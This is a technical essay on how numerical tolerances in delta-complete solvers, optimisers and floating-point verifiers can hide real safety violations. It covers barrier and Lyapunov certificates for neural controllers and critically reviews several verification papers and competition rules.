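Some queries contain equations that recomputing the output doesn't remove. A check on a barrier B, for example, may ask for a state where B(x) is exactly zero and the system is moving the wrong way. Rounded numbers almost never satisfy such an equation exactly, so plugging in the witness usually can't confirm that such a state exists. An engineer can sometimes prove that the witness box contains an exact solution without writing that solution down.

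If a continuous function of one variable changes sign between two points, it equals zero somewhere between them. For example, tanh(x) − 0.9640 is continuous, and it is about −0.00004 at x = 1.999 and about +0.00003 at x = 2, so it has a zero between those points.

The topological degree extends this idea to several equations in the same number of variables. It is a whole number that a program can compute for a function on a box, as long as the function has no zero on the box's edge. If the degree is not zero, the box contains a solution. In one dimension, it is half the difference between the signs at the two ends. For f(x) = x on [−1, 1], the signs are −1 and +1, so the degree is 1. For f(x) = x², both signs are +1 and the degree is 0, even though x² = 0 has a solution.

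Cimatti, Griggio, Lipparini and Sebastiani built a solver around this test in 2022. Lipparini and Ratschan (2023), in *Satisfiability of Non-Linear Transcendental Arithmetic as a Certificate Search Problem*, turned it into a search for a certificate that a separate program can check. An optimizer first looks for a point that nearly satisfies the formula. The method then picks one constraint from each clause, fixes enough variables at their current values to leave as many free variables as equations, and builds a box around the point. The certificate is valid if the degree on the box is not zero and interval arithmetic shows that every chosen inequality holds throughout the box.

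dReal's documentation example shows why it helps to fix variables. It has one equation and three unknowns. With x and y fixed at the middle of their printed intervals, sin(x) + cos(y) is about 0.06837. The interval printed for z runs from 0.06815 to 0.06859, so the box does contain an exact solution, and in this case delta-sat could have been sat.

Lipparini and Ratschan tested the method on 1,931 benchmarks. Their best version proved that 427 of them have solutions, including 334 that no other solver had settled either way. Checking a certificate took a median of 0.1 percent of the time needed to find it.

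The degree test misses solutions that a tiny perturbation could remove, such as the one for x² = 0. It also can't handle systems with more equations than variables. An output that rises just to its threshold and then falls gives the same kind of equation as x² = 0, so the test doesn't help in the boundary case.

Older tests from interval analysis are easier to program but less powerful. The interval Newton test uses bounds on the derivative to compute a new box from the old one. If the new box lies inside the old one, it contains an exact solution. If the two boxes don't overlap, the old box contains no solution, so the test can also show that a witness is spurious. It fails on x³ = 0, where the derivative is zero at the solution, whereas the degree test succeeds. Ruling out one box doesn't rule out solutions elsewhere in the allowed inputs, and failing to find a certificate is not evidence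 of safety.

The 2026 solver from Gallego-Hernández and colleagues can return sat, unsat or delta-sat. It replaces each sine or exponential with a new variable, solves the remaining polynomial problem exactly, and checks the solution against the real functions. If the check refutes the solution, the solver adds a polynomial constraint that rules it out and tries again. If the check can neither confirm nor refute the solution at the given delta, the solver returns delta-sat.

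The first run, with delta at 0.001, gave 101 sat, 954 unsat and 230 delta-sat answers. A second run kept lowering delta instead of stopping at delta-sat, and settled 17 of the 230. Nine had solutions and eight did not. The other 213 stayed open after 1,000 seconds each, and 17 cases are too few to say much about them.

### Three verdicts instead of two

A safety report based on such a solver needs three verdicts. A property is proved safe if the solver answered unsat on the original formula, including any error budget written into it. It is confirmed unsafe if somebody has shown that an exact solution exists, by rigorously evaluating an input or using an existence test. Everything else is undetermined, including a delta-sat answer whose witness turned out to be spurious. The neuron is proved safe at t = 0.97 and confirmed unsafe at t = 0.9640 once somebody evaluates x = 2. At t = 0.9641 it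 is either proved safe or undetermined, depending on how tight the solver's bounds are.

The verdict can also differ from one part of the input range to another. The Rsolver manual page *Produced Output* describes a solver that returns three sets of boxes: where the formula is certainly true, where it is certainly false, and where nothing is known. The map of 400 cells for the lane-marker network has the same form. It shows where the network's estimates are provably good, which is more useful than one verdict for the whole range. But a car could stay within the proved cells only if it knew its distance and angle from something other than this camera.

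## How a tolerance can hide a real violation

In every case so far, the solver searched for a violation, so loosening the constraints could only make violations easier to find, and the worst outcome was a false alarm. If an engineer instead gives the solver the safety property itself and lets it loosen that property, the solver can accept a system that breaks its safety limit.

The neuron's output reaches 0.96403, so it violates the property that the output never exceeds 0.9640. With a delta of 0.001, the loosened property is that the output never exceeds 0.965, which is true. Anyone who takes this as proof of the original property accepts a threshold that the neuron exceeds. With the same delta, a threshold of 0.9631 would also pass, although the output exceeds it by more than 0.0009.

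The loosened statement proves that the output never exceeds the threshold by more than delta, so an engineer can honestly report 0.965 as the proven limit, but not the stricter 0.964. To prove 0.964, the engineer can set the threshold at 0.963 and loosen that instead. This neuron would fail that test, as it should.

### Searching for a design that works for every input

The mistake is easiest to make when a solver helps to design a system. The engineer asks whether some controller setting keeps the system safe for every input, a question expressed as an exists-forall formula. Because the engineer wants a solution, delta-sat is now the favourable answer, but the solver reaches it by loosening the safety condition.

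Suppose the engineer may multiply the neuron's output by a gain between 0.9 and 1.1, and wants a gain that keeps the result at or below 0.9640 for every x. Any gain up to about 0.99997 works. The loosened condition also allows gains up to about 1.001, and a delta-complete solver may return one of those instead of a safe one. With a gain of 1.001, the output reaches 0.96499, which is over the limit.

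Kong and colleagues built a delta-complete solver for such formulas. It keeps a box of possible settings, looks for an input that breaks the condition for settings in the box, and prunes the settings that fail on that input. The search for a bad input has its own tolerance, so it can return an input that only nearly breaks the condition. Such an input rules out no settings, so pruning stalls. The solver then keeps splitting the box until it is tiny and may answer delta-sat for settings that don't meet even the loosened condition.

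Their remedy uses three numbers in a fixed order, δ′ < ε < delta. The solver looks for inputs that break the condition by at least ε, and it runs this search with the smaller tolerance δ′. There are two possible results:

- If the search finds an input, that input breaks the condition by at least ε − δ′. This is more than zero, so the counterexample is genuine.
- If it finds none, no input breaks the condition by as much as ε, so the loosened condition holds everywhere.

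In the experiments, ε was 0.99 times delta and δ′ was 0.98 times delta. With delta at 0.001, every counterexample is a real violation of at least 0.00001, but a setting that passes can still violate the condition by almost 0.00099. The error control ensures that the delta-sat answer is correct as defined, meaning that some setting satisfies the loosened condition for every input, but it does not ensure that the setting is safe.

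The solver also loosens the part of the formula that defines which inputs count. One of their examples uses a function to prove that a pendulum settles to rest. The function must be positive and fall over time at every state in a ring, where the squared distance from rest is between 0.01 and 1. The formula is therefore true if each state either meets these requirements or lies outside the ring. With delta at 0.05, a state counts as outside if its squared distance is at most 0.06 or at least 0.95. The guarantee therefore starts about 0.245 from rest, although the engineer asked for 0.1.

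Inside the smaller ring, the pendulum example is sound because the formula's conditions are stricter than necessary. It requires a value above 0.5 and a rate of change below −0.5, and both stay far from zero after loosening by 0.05. The second example, an oscillator whose stiffness varies with time, requires only a positive value and a negative rate, so the loosened formula allows the function to rise at a rate of up to 0.05. A direct calculation shows that the function found for this example does fall at every time in the query, but the delta-sat answer didn't prove it.

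An engineer can get a sound design from such a search by first tightening every constraint by at least delta. This includes expanding the region by delta at each edge. In the pendulum example, the inner edge is at 0.01, so expanding the region by a delta of 0.05 would take in the resting point. The function has to be zero there, so no candidate could pass until delta was below 0.01.

*Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming* separates the search for a design from its approval, which is often simpler. Any method, however loose, can propose a design, and a solver then looks for a violation by that fixed design. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) states the resulting guarantee for its own method. The property holds for the model if the method finds a certificate, but failure to find one is inconclusive.

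### Reading the wrong number from an optimiser

Some verifiers compute the largest value that a network's output can take and compare it with the limit. As it runs, the optimiser tracks the best value found so far, which some actual input achieves, and a proven bound, which no input can exceed. The true maximum lies between them.

Optimisers usually stop before the two numbers are equal. Gurobi, a widely used commercial optimiser, labels a result "optimal" once the difference is less than a set fraction of the best value found. The default fraction is 10⁻⁴, according to Gurobi's *MIPGap* documentation.

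Suppose the limit is 3, the best value found is 2.9999 and the proven upper bound is 3.0002. The gap is about one part in ten thousand, so an optimiser with a setting close to Gurobi's default would stop here. An engineer who reads 2.9999 as the maximum will approve the network, although some input may produce 3.0001. The upper bound doesn't prove a violation either, so the property is undetermined and the optimiser should run longer with a smaller gap. Approval requires a proven upper bound at or below 3. If the verifier instead minimises a quantity that must stay above a limit, the proven lower bound must be above that limit.

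The default suits most users' problems. Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* support page addresses decision-makers who worry that the tolerance could "leave money on the table". A company planning deliveries gets the plan the optimiser found, at a cost within 0.01 percent of the lowest possible. In a safety check, however, the inputs that matter are the ones the optimiser hasn't found. The gap is also relative, so the same setting allows an error of about 0.3 for a quantity near 3,000.

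Several methods for certifying neural controllers depend on using the right value from the solver. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) accepts a certificate if the maximum of an expression is below zero, and otherwise uses the state with the largest value as a counterexample. If the solver stops with a gap between the largest value it found and the upper bound it proved, only an upper bound below zero justifies acceptance.

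*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry et al., 2021) certifies controllers for a pendulum and for quadrotor drones when two maximum violations both equal zero. The violation is always zero at the goal state, so the best value found can be zero even for a bad candidate whose violations the optimiser has not found yet. The proof therefore depends entirely on the upper bound on each maximum violation. Gurobi's relative gap divides by the best value found, which is zero here, so an engineer has to rely on an absolute tolerance, and any positive tolerance can hide a violation of that size.

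Optimisers may also satisfy their constraints only approximately. *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations* (Roux, 2022) shows a polynomial that an optimiser proposed as an invariant for a short program. Two of its terms have a coefficient of −5 × 10⁻⁷, which looks like numerical residue where an exact method would have put zero. Along one axis, one of these terms makes the polynomial negative beyond about 2,200, whereas without it the polynomial would be positive everywhere on that axis. The program starts with values no larger than 1.5, so this may never matter, but that needs a separate proof. Roux warns that such optimisation can give incorrect results "without warning".

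### Rounding inside verifiers that claim exact answers

A complete verifier, in the usual sense, is supposed to return either a proof or a genuine counterexample, with no delta for the user to set. But most of these verifiers compute with rounded numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020) found in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding error can make such a verifier certify a network as robust where the running network is not.

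Rounding error is harder to manage than dReal's tolerance because nobody chose its size or wrote it down. A user sees an ordinary proof and has no reason to add a margin. A verifier can account for its own rounding by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which makes its bounds reliable but somewhat looser and slower to compute. However, the deployed network also rounds, and different hardware may round differently.

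Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier editions of the main annual contest for these tools accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small amount. The organisers concluded that this "changes the verification problem itself". One tool could prove a property while another returned a counterexample to the loosened version, and both answers could count as correct.

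Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy the original constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on that input in a fixed software environment. If the output also satisfies the constraints exactly, the counterexample is confirmed, and any tool that answered unsat loses 150 points, whereas a correct answer earns 10. If the output misses the constraints by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't count against tools that answered unsat.

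With the neuron's threshold at 0.9641, the input x = 2 falls short of violating the property by about 0.00007. Submitting it as a counterexample would earn full points, and so would a proof that the property holds. At 0.9640, the same input is a confirmed counterexample, and an unsat answer would incur the penalty. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can't settle cases extremely close to the boundary, because the reference run uses rounded numbers. A wrong proof could therefore go undetected if the only violations are as small as the rounding error.

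### Small errors at every step

When a system runs for a long time, a small tolerance can add up to a large violation. A typical safety certificate is a function V of the system's state that is low at the start and high in every unsafe state. If V never rises from one step to the next, the system can never become unsafe. Now suppose that a verifier applies a tolerance to this condition and accepts any step on which V rises by at most delta. Each step then adds at most delta, so

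V after k steps ≤ V at the start + k · delta.

If every unsafe state has a V more than 0.5 above the starting value, then with delta at 0.001 the certificate guarantees safety for 0.5 / 0.001 = 500 steps, or 5 seconds for a controller that runs at 100 steps a second. Lowering delta to 10⁻⁶ extends the guarantee to 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, but no positive delta guarantees safety for an unlimited run.

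A worst-case example is a cart that starts half a metre from a wall and moves one millimetre closer at every step, with V as the distance it has covered in metres. Every step passes the loosened check, but the cart still reaches the wall.

None of this happens if the solver searches for a state from which V rises and returns unsat. But errors in the model accumulate in the same way. If wind can push V up by 0.001 more per step than the model allows, an exact proof about the model also covers only 500 steps of the real machine.

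Accumulation is much less of a problem if V shrinks. Suppose V is never negative and each step multiplies it by 0.9 before adding an error of at most delta. The latest error counts in full, the one before it counts 0.9 times, the one before that 0.81 times, and so on. Together they never exceed

delta · (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = delta / (1 − 0.9) = 0.01.

This is far below 0.5, so the guarantee lasts for ever.

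How well this works depends on how fast V shrinks. If V shrinks by a factor of 0.999 per step, the limit on the accumulated error is 0.001 / 0.001 = 1, twice the available gap. The factor has to be below 0.998 to keep the limit under 0.5. For a given delta, running the controller faster raises the limit, because V shrinks less in each step. A factor of 0.9 at 100 steps a second corresponds to about 0.99 at 1,000 steps a second, which raises the limit from 0.01 to about 0.095. Many safety certificates require only that V doesn't rise, so they don't guarantee any shrinkage to limit the error.

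Shrinkage helps less when the disturbances are random. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, bound the probability that such a system becomes unsafe within N steps. Their function is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state and starts at γ or below. If its expected value may rise by β per step, the probability is at most γ + βN. With γ = 0 and β = 0.001, this is 50 percent after 500 steps. If the function also shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, the bound becomes

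1 − (1 − γ)(1 − β)ᴺ,

which is about 39 percent after 500 steps and 99 percent after 5,000. The certificate allows a new random disturbance at every step, so the bound keeps climbing towards certainty.

A system may only need a guarantee for a limited time. Xue (2024), in *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems*, argues that finite-time verification matters more in practice because most real systems operate within well-defined time limits. A five-second guarantee could cover an emergency stop but not a car journey, so a safety claim based on a finite-time certificate has to state the number of steps it covers.

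A certificate can also be allowed to rise temporarily without limiting the length of the run. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains neural networks as certificates that may rise by up to ε on a single step. The certificate starts at or below zero. From any state where it is at or below zero, its value k steps later must be no higher than at that state. It can therefore reach at most (k − 1)ε in between, and every unsafe state must have a value above that. With ε = 0.001 and k = 11, the certificate never exceeds 0.01, however long the system runs.

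This tolerance is sound because ε is part of the statement that the solver checks, and the certificate still needs an unsat answer. If a verifier also accepted a small error in the k-step condition, the drift would return, but it would add one delta every k steps instead of every step.

### Moving a bound until the check succeeds

*LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) shifts a bound that might be slightly wrong until dReal can prove it. Verifiers for large networks often replace each activation function with two straight lines, one above the curve and one below, over the interval of possible inputs. Combining these lines layer by layer gives a range for the network's output. If an upper line dips below the curve anywhere, the computed range can leave out real outputs, and the verifier may approve an unsafe network.

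Experts have derived suitable lines by hand for common functions such as ReLU and tanh. LinSyn finds them automatically for any activation function that dReal can handle, including newer ones such as GELU and Swish. For an upper line, it works as follows:

1. It samples points on the curve and computes the lowest-lying line that is above all of them. The line may still cut through the curve between samples. For example, a line through the sigmoid at x = 0.25 and x = 1.5 passes about 0.016 below the curve in between.
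2. A fast local optimiser estimates how far the line dips below the curve, usually to within 10⁻⁸, though it can miss the deepest point.
3. LinSyn raises the line by this estimate, plus 10⁻⁶ for errors in the estimate, plus twice delta. Delta is 10⁻⁷.
4. dReal searches for an input where the curve is above the raised line. If it answers unsat, LinSyn uses the line. Otherwise LinSyn raises the line by another 10⁻⁶ and asks again.

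The unsat answer is what makes the line sound. The added delta only gives dReal enough room to reach that answer.

The extra shift costs almost nothing in tightness. Unless dReal asks for more, it is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, more than ten thousand times smaller than the 0.016 correction in the sigmoid example. Paulsen and Wang compared LinSyn with the standard method in auto_LiRPA, a framework that bounds a complicated function by breaking it into simpler ones. LinSyn's final output ranges were often two to five times narrower. The main cost is time, as these results for image and text classifiers show:

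| Network | Certified by auto_LiRPA | Time | Certified by LinSyn | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, Swish | 34% | 15 s | 76% | 796 s |
| Handwritten digits, GELU | 1% | 359 s | 72% | 814 s |
| Small colour images, Swish | 3% | 69 s | 35% | 1,077 s |
| Film reviews, sigmoid and tanh | 93% | 37 s | 91% | 1,074 s |

An input counts as certified if the tool proves that small changes to it can't change the network's answer. The times cover the whole method, including the search for candidate lines, so the dReal check alone took less time. A larger delta could make that check faster but would require a larger shift. In the last row, LinSyn took about 29 times as long and certified slightly fewer inputs. Paulsen and Wang explain that the activations in that network multiply two unrelated quantities, so breaking them into parts loses little information.

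The comparison is from 2022, and the standard tools have improved since then. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, builds on auto_LiRPA and can split the input intervals of general nonlinear functions to tighten its bounds. It runs in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point. LinSyn proves that each line is on the correct side of its curve, but the final range is proven only if the framework that combines thousands of these lines also accounts for its own rounding errors.

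## Stability proofs, where the margin shrinks to zero

A controller for a drone or a robot arm usually has a target state, such as hovering level, and engineers want a proof that the system returns there after a disturbance. They often use delta-complete solvers for these proofs when the controller or the certificate is a smooth neural network. But the margin of this property is exactly zero at the target, so every positive delta is larger than the margin.

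The usual proof relies on a Lyapunov function, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. It is a function V of the system's state x that behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction. With the target placed at x = 0, and V̇ standing for the rate at which V changes as the system moves, the conditions are

V(0) = 0, and both V(x) > 0 and V̇(x) < 0 for every other x in some region around the target.

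If they hold, the system is asymptotically stable, meaning that when it starts close enough to the target, it stays close and converges to it. V also helps determine which starting states are close enough. If all the states with V at or below some level c lie well inside the region, V cannot rise past c, so a system that starts in this set never leaves it and converges to the target. Engineers call such a set a region of attraction. It supports both a safety claim (the system never leaves) and a stability claim (the system converges), and one can fail while the other holds.

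### Why no delta is small enough

The system dx/dt = −x moves towards zero from any starting point. With V = x², we get V̇ = −2x², and all the conditions hold. The unsafe formula requires a nonzero x with x² ≤ 0 or −2x² ≥ 0, so it has no solution. Loosening the second inequality by delta gives −2x² ≥ −delta, which every x within √(delta/2) of zero satisfies. For delta = 0.001, that distance is about 0.022. Dividing delta by 10,000 divides the distance by only 100, and the distance stays above zero for any positive delta.

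The same thing happens with any smooth V. At the target, V is zero by definition, and V̇ is zero because the system is at rest. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* that the target satisfies the loosened version of the inequality they want to check for every positive delta. A solver with tight bounds could still answer unsat for the neuron at a threshold of 0.9641, but better bounds don't help here. As Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) point out in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, interval bounds near the target inherently contain zero, so the solver cannot discard the boxes there.

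Every stable system can get a delta-sat answer, including dx/dt = −x, which is about as robust as a system can be. This weakens the argument that delta-sat exposes a fragile system. The argument is partly right, because convergence to one exact point is fragile. If a steady wind changes the system to dx/dt = −x + 0.001, it settles at 0.001 instead of 0. Settling near the target is still robust, but delta-sat doesn't distinguish a system that does this from one that runs away.

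### A ball left out around the target

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, train a controller and a Lyapunov function V together. V is a small tanh network, and the controller starts from a standard linear design. Training reduces violations of the Lyapunov conditions on sampled states. As in the training of neural barrier certificates, dReal's witnesses are added to the training samples, and the loop ends when dReal returns unsat.

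To keep dReal away from the target, their unsafe formula leaves out a small ball around it:

x₁² + … + xₙ² ≥ ε, and either V(x) ≤ 0 or V̇(x) ≥ 0.

The paper describes the states inside the ball as "physically insignificant" disturbances. It also says that the choice of delta does not affect the guarantee, which is correct for an unsat answer. It later states that neither parameter affects the stability guarantees, but ε does, because it sets the size of the ball, which the unsafe formula doesn't cover.

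During training, delta was 0.01 and ε was 0.25. Chang and colleagues then repeated the final check with a smaller ε. Since the formula compares ε with a squared distance, the radius of the ball is √ε, or 0.5 during training. They state the size of the verified region for three of their four systems:

| System | Verified out to | ε in the final check | Radius left out | Share of verified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
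| Inverted pendulum | 6 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 3% |
| Vehicle following a circle | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 12.5% |
| Two-link balancing robot | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 20% |

These distances combine angles with speeds or positions. For the pendulum, 0.2 could mean a lean of about 11 degrees. For the vehicle, 0.1 could mean being off course by a tenth of the circle's radius, which could be significant, depending on what is beside the track. For the two-link robot, the ball given by the training value of ε would have filled the whole region later verified, so that result depends entirely on the final check. The paper's pseudocode calls ε a radius, which conflicts with its formula. If the pseudocode is right, the balls have radii of only 0.04 and 0.01, at most 2 percent of the verified radius.

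The paper advises keeping delta far below ε but doesn't say whether delta changed for the final check. If it stayed at 0.01, then for ε = 0.01 the loosened formula requires only that the squared distance be at least zero. The target satisfies that, so the solver would always have been allowed to return delta-sat. Its unsat answers would still be valid, but it was not guaranteed to return them.

A small ball can hide a completely different behaviour. Consider

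dx/dt = x − 400x³, with V = x².

Here V̇ = 2x² − 800x⁴, which is negative whenever x is more than 0.05 from zero. With ε = 0.01, the formula covers only states at least 0.1 from the target. If delta is 0.001, a delta-complete solver must return unsat. Yet the target is unstable, because even a small push away from zero grows until the system settles at 0.05 or −0.05.

The ball can also hide failures of V itself. Training only pushes V(0) towards zero, so the network's minimum need not lie exactly at the target. Suppose that, for the system dx/dt = −x, training produces V = (x − 0.01)². Then V̇ = −2x(x − 0.01), which is positive for x between 0 and 0.01. These are real violations of the Lyapunov conditions rather than numerical artefacts, even though the system is stable and a better V would prove it.

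The safety claim still holds, although the ball removes the proof that the system converges to the target. If the edge of the set where V ≤ c lies outside the ball, V is falling everywhere along that edge, so a system that starts inside the set cannot leave. For example, the system that comes to rest at ±0.05 stays within 0.2 of zero if it starts within 0.2 of zero.

Another shortcut in the paper is more damaging. For the ducted fan (a small hovering aircraft) and the linked robots, Chang and colleagues "numerically relaxed the conditions slightly" after training had converged, to avoid numerical trouble in dReal. They don't state in the main text how or by how much they relaxed the conditions, and they refer readers to the project's website for the effects. Suppose they required only that V̇ stay below some small positive number τ. V could then rise slowly at the edge of the region, and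 these rises would add up over a long run, just as per-step errors do. The system could drift out of the region, so the safety claim would fail along with the stability claim. Proving that V strictly falls along the edge would restore the safety claim. Without that proof, or at least the details of the relaxation, the paper's claim of a "provable guarantee of stability" is unsupported for two of its four systems.

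Later authors noticed the missing ball. Liu and colleagues (2023) mention it and offer a remedy. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos say in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) that "delta-Lyapunov functions", for which they cite Chang and colleagues, fail to certify asymptotic stability near the target. That name slightly misplaces the blame, since the gap in the proof is the ball, which is left out because of delta.

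### Claiming less

An engineer can accept the gap and claim only that the system stays near the target. In 2019, Gao and other co-authors called a property of this kind ε-stability and proposed proof rules for it that tolerate numerical error. Ordinary stability means that for any distance, however small, the system stays within that distance of the target if it starts close enough. ε-stability requires this only for distances of at least ε.

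A rule for proving it can use two balls around the target, one inside the other:

- V is at most b in the inner ball.
- V is at least a everywhere outside the outer ball, where a is larger than b.
- V falls at a rate of at least γ everywhere outside the inner ball.

If the system starts in the inner ball, V is at most b. If it then leaves the inner ball, V decreases, so V never reaches a and the system never leaves the outer ball. All three conditions can hold with a positive margin, and then the solver must return unsat on each for a small enough delta.

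For dx/dt = x − 400x³, the inner radius could be 0.1 and the outer radius 0.12, with b = 0.011, a = 0.013 and γ = 0.05. A delta of 0.0001 is then small enough. The system therefore stays within 0.12 of the target, x = 0, if it starts within 0.1, even though the target is unstable.

The outer ball may have to be much larger than the inner one. Suppose V = x² + 25y². On a ball of radius 0.1, V is as high as 0.25, at y = 0.1. If the system leaves the ball there, V has to fall from 0.25, but the conditions on V still allow x to reach almost 0.5. A proof that leaves out a ball of radius 0.1 would then show only that the system ends up within 0.5 of the origin. For the two-link robot, that is the whole verified region. One could probably restate Chang and colleagues' results for the pendulum and the vehicle as claims of this kind, but that requires the highest value of V on the ball, which they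 don't report.

The same reasoning can turn a tolerated error into a larger settling region, provided that V falls faster further from the target. Suppose a solver proves

V̇ ≤ −‖x‖² + τ,

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the target. V then falls whenever that distance exceeds √τ, which is about 0.032 for τ = 0.001. The system approaches the smallest set of the form V ≤ c that contains a ball of this radius. A bare bound of V̇ < τ gives no such region, because it allows V to rise everywhere.

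The weaker claim is enough for many machines. A drone that hovers within three centimetres of its target is fine, and wind would prevent exact convergence anyway. But the claim must state the size of the settling region, so that someone can check whether it is acceptable.

### Dividing out the part that vanishes

A delta-complete solver can also be used to prove convergence to the exact target, by giving it a different inequality to check. Both sides of the original inequality shrink to zero at the target, about as fast as the square of the distance to it. If one can divide out that square beforehand, the solver gets an inequality with a positive margin. Liu and colleagues do this in four steps.

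1. They split the dynamics into a linear part and a remainder, dx/dt = Ax + g(x), where g shrinks faster than x near the target.
2. They choose V = xᵀPx, where P is a matrix that satisfies PA + AᵀP = −Q for some positive definite Q, such as the identity. This is a standard calculation, and it works if the linear part alone pulls the system back to the target. It gives V̇ = −xᵀQx + 2xᵀPg(x). The first term is at most −λ‖x‖², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Q. V therefore falls if 2xᵀPg(x) ≤ r‖x‖² for some r slightly below λ. At the target this reads 0 ≤ 0, so dReal may return a spurious witness nearby.
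3. They apply the mean value theorem. Since g(0) = 0, g(x) equals the average of its derivative Dg along the straight line from the target to x, multiplied by x. This means that 2xᵀPg(x) is at most ‖x‖² times the largest value of 2‖P·Dg‖ on that line.
4. They cancel ‖x‖². The solver now only has to check that 2‖P·Dg(x)‖ ≤ r wherever xᵀPx ≤ c. That set contains the whole line from the target to each of its points, so checking every point covers every line.

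At the target, Dg is zero and r is positive, so the new inequality holds with a margin of r. Because Dg is continuous, there is some positive c for which the answer must be unsat when delta is small enough.

The system dx/dt = −x + x³ shows the benefit and the drawback. With V = x²/2, V falls if x⁴ ≤ r·x², where r can be 0.9999. A solver that checks this directly can return a point near zero for any delta. After the four steps, the condition is 3x² ≤ 0.9999, which becomes 0 ≤ 0.9999 at the target. The system converges from everywhere between −1 and 1, but the condition holds only out to about 0.577, so the argument proves exact convergence on a little more than half of the true range.

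To recover the rest, Liu and colleagues train a neural network W to cover as much of the true region as possible. dReal checks that W falls at some minimum rate wherever it lies between two levels, c₁ and c₂, and that every state with W ≤ c₁ is inside the region already proved with V. A system that starts with W ≤ c₂ therefore reaches the inner region in finite time and converges from there, as long as the set W ≤ c₂ doesn't touch the edge of the range that dReal searched. None of these checks involves a margin that shrinks to zero.

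They tried this on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable test system. The inner region was a small ellipse. A network with two layers of 10 neurons extended it to 87 percent of the true region, and dReal took 31 seconds to verify the result. Three layers of 10 extended it to 96 percent, but verification took almost seven hours.

*LyZNet* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) describes a Python tool that automates the procedure. On a model of two connected power generators, the tool verified 82 percent of the true region, compared with 19 percent for a sixth-degree polynomial from an established method. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that needs no neural network. For an inverted pendulum with a fixed linear controller, dReal confirmed within a millisecond that the inequality holds for all states, which proves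 convergence from any starting state. The only nonlinear term is the sine of the angle. Its slope never differs by more than 2 from its slope at the target. Calculating from the matrices, 2‖P·Dg‖ stays below about 0.98, and r is 0.9999.

### How large the inner region has to be

Other methods keep the ball in the solver's formula but prove separately that the system behaves well inside it. There must then be no gap between the regions the two proofs cover.

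Bechihi and Kapnopoulos make V positive by construction, adding a quadratic term to the squared difference between a network's output and its output at the target. They bound the curvature of the dynamics and the network, and use these bounds to calculate a radius within which V must fall. dReal checks only the states further out. The formula looks like the one in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, but the radius comes from a proof instead of a judgement about physical significance. In their experiments they set the radius to 10⁻⁴, but they don't report the calculated value for either test system. The proof is complete only if that value is at least 10⁻⁴.

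A very small ball also makes the problem harder for the solver. At the ball's edge, V̇ is roughly proportional to the square of the radius, so cutting the radius by a factor of ten cuts the margin by a factor of about a hundred.

Hu and colleagues give an explicit condition for combining the two proofs. Their check outside the ball shows that the system enters the ball but not where, so the ellipse covered by the local proof must contain the entire ball. If the local analysis works out to some distance and the ellipse is twice as long as it is wide, the ball's radius must be less than half that distance. When the condition fails, their method rejects the controller and returns to training.

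Their own proof has a gap here. The local analysis needs an upper bound on the second derivatives of the dynamics inside the ball, and they estimate it as the largest value at many sampled points. If a larger value lies between samples, the ellipse would be too big, and the proof could then cover states from which V rises. Interval arithmetic could give a true upper bound, but the ellipse would be smaller. Until someone computes such a bound, the convergence claim depends partly on sampling, even though dReal's unsat result outside the ball is rigorous.

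### Networks that satisfy the conditions near the target

The four-step argument needs a linear part that pulls the system back. The system dx/dt = −x³ also converges to zero, but its linear part is zero, so the argument never gets started. Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, extends the approach to systems like this one. He starts with a simple function V₀ that is known to work near the target and multiplies it by a correction:

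V(x) = V₀(x) · exp(N(x) − N(0)),

where N is an ordinary tanh network. The exponential is always positive, so V is positive wherever V₀ is. At the target the exponent is zero, so V behaves almost exactly like V₀ nearby. Liu proves that V therefore satisfies the Lyapunov conditions in some neighbourhood of the target, whatever weights training produces.

The size of that neighbourhood depends on the weights, so the method still needs a check. Liu replaces V̇ with V̇/V and also divides by a power of the distance to the target, which depends on how fast the dynamics vanish. For dx/dt = −x with V = x², V̇/V is −2 everywhere except at the target. For dx/dt = −x³ with the same V, it is −2x², and dividing that by x² also gives −2, so the margin no longer shrinks near the target. The expression is 0/0 at the target, so explicit bounds cover a small ball around it and a solver checks the rest.

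Liu verified two systems this way, each with both dReal and α,β-CROWN. For the generator model, dReal took about 17 minutes with 48 parallel jobs, and α,β-CROWN took 20 seconds on a GPU. The other system had a cubic leading part for which no polynomial Lyapunov function exists. dReal took about six minutes to verify it, and α,β-CROWN took just under one.

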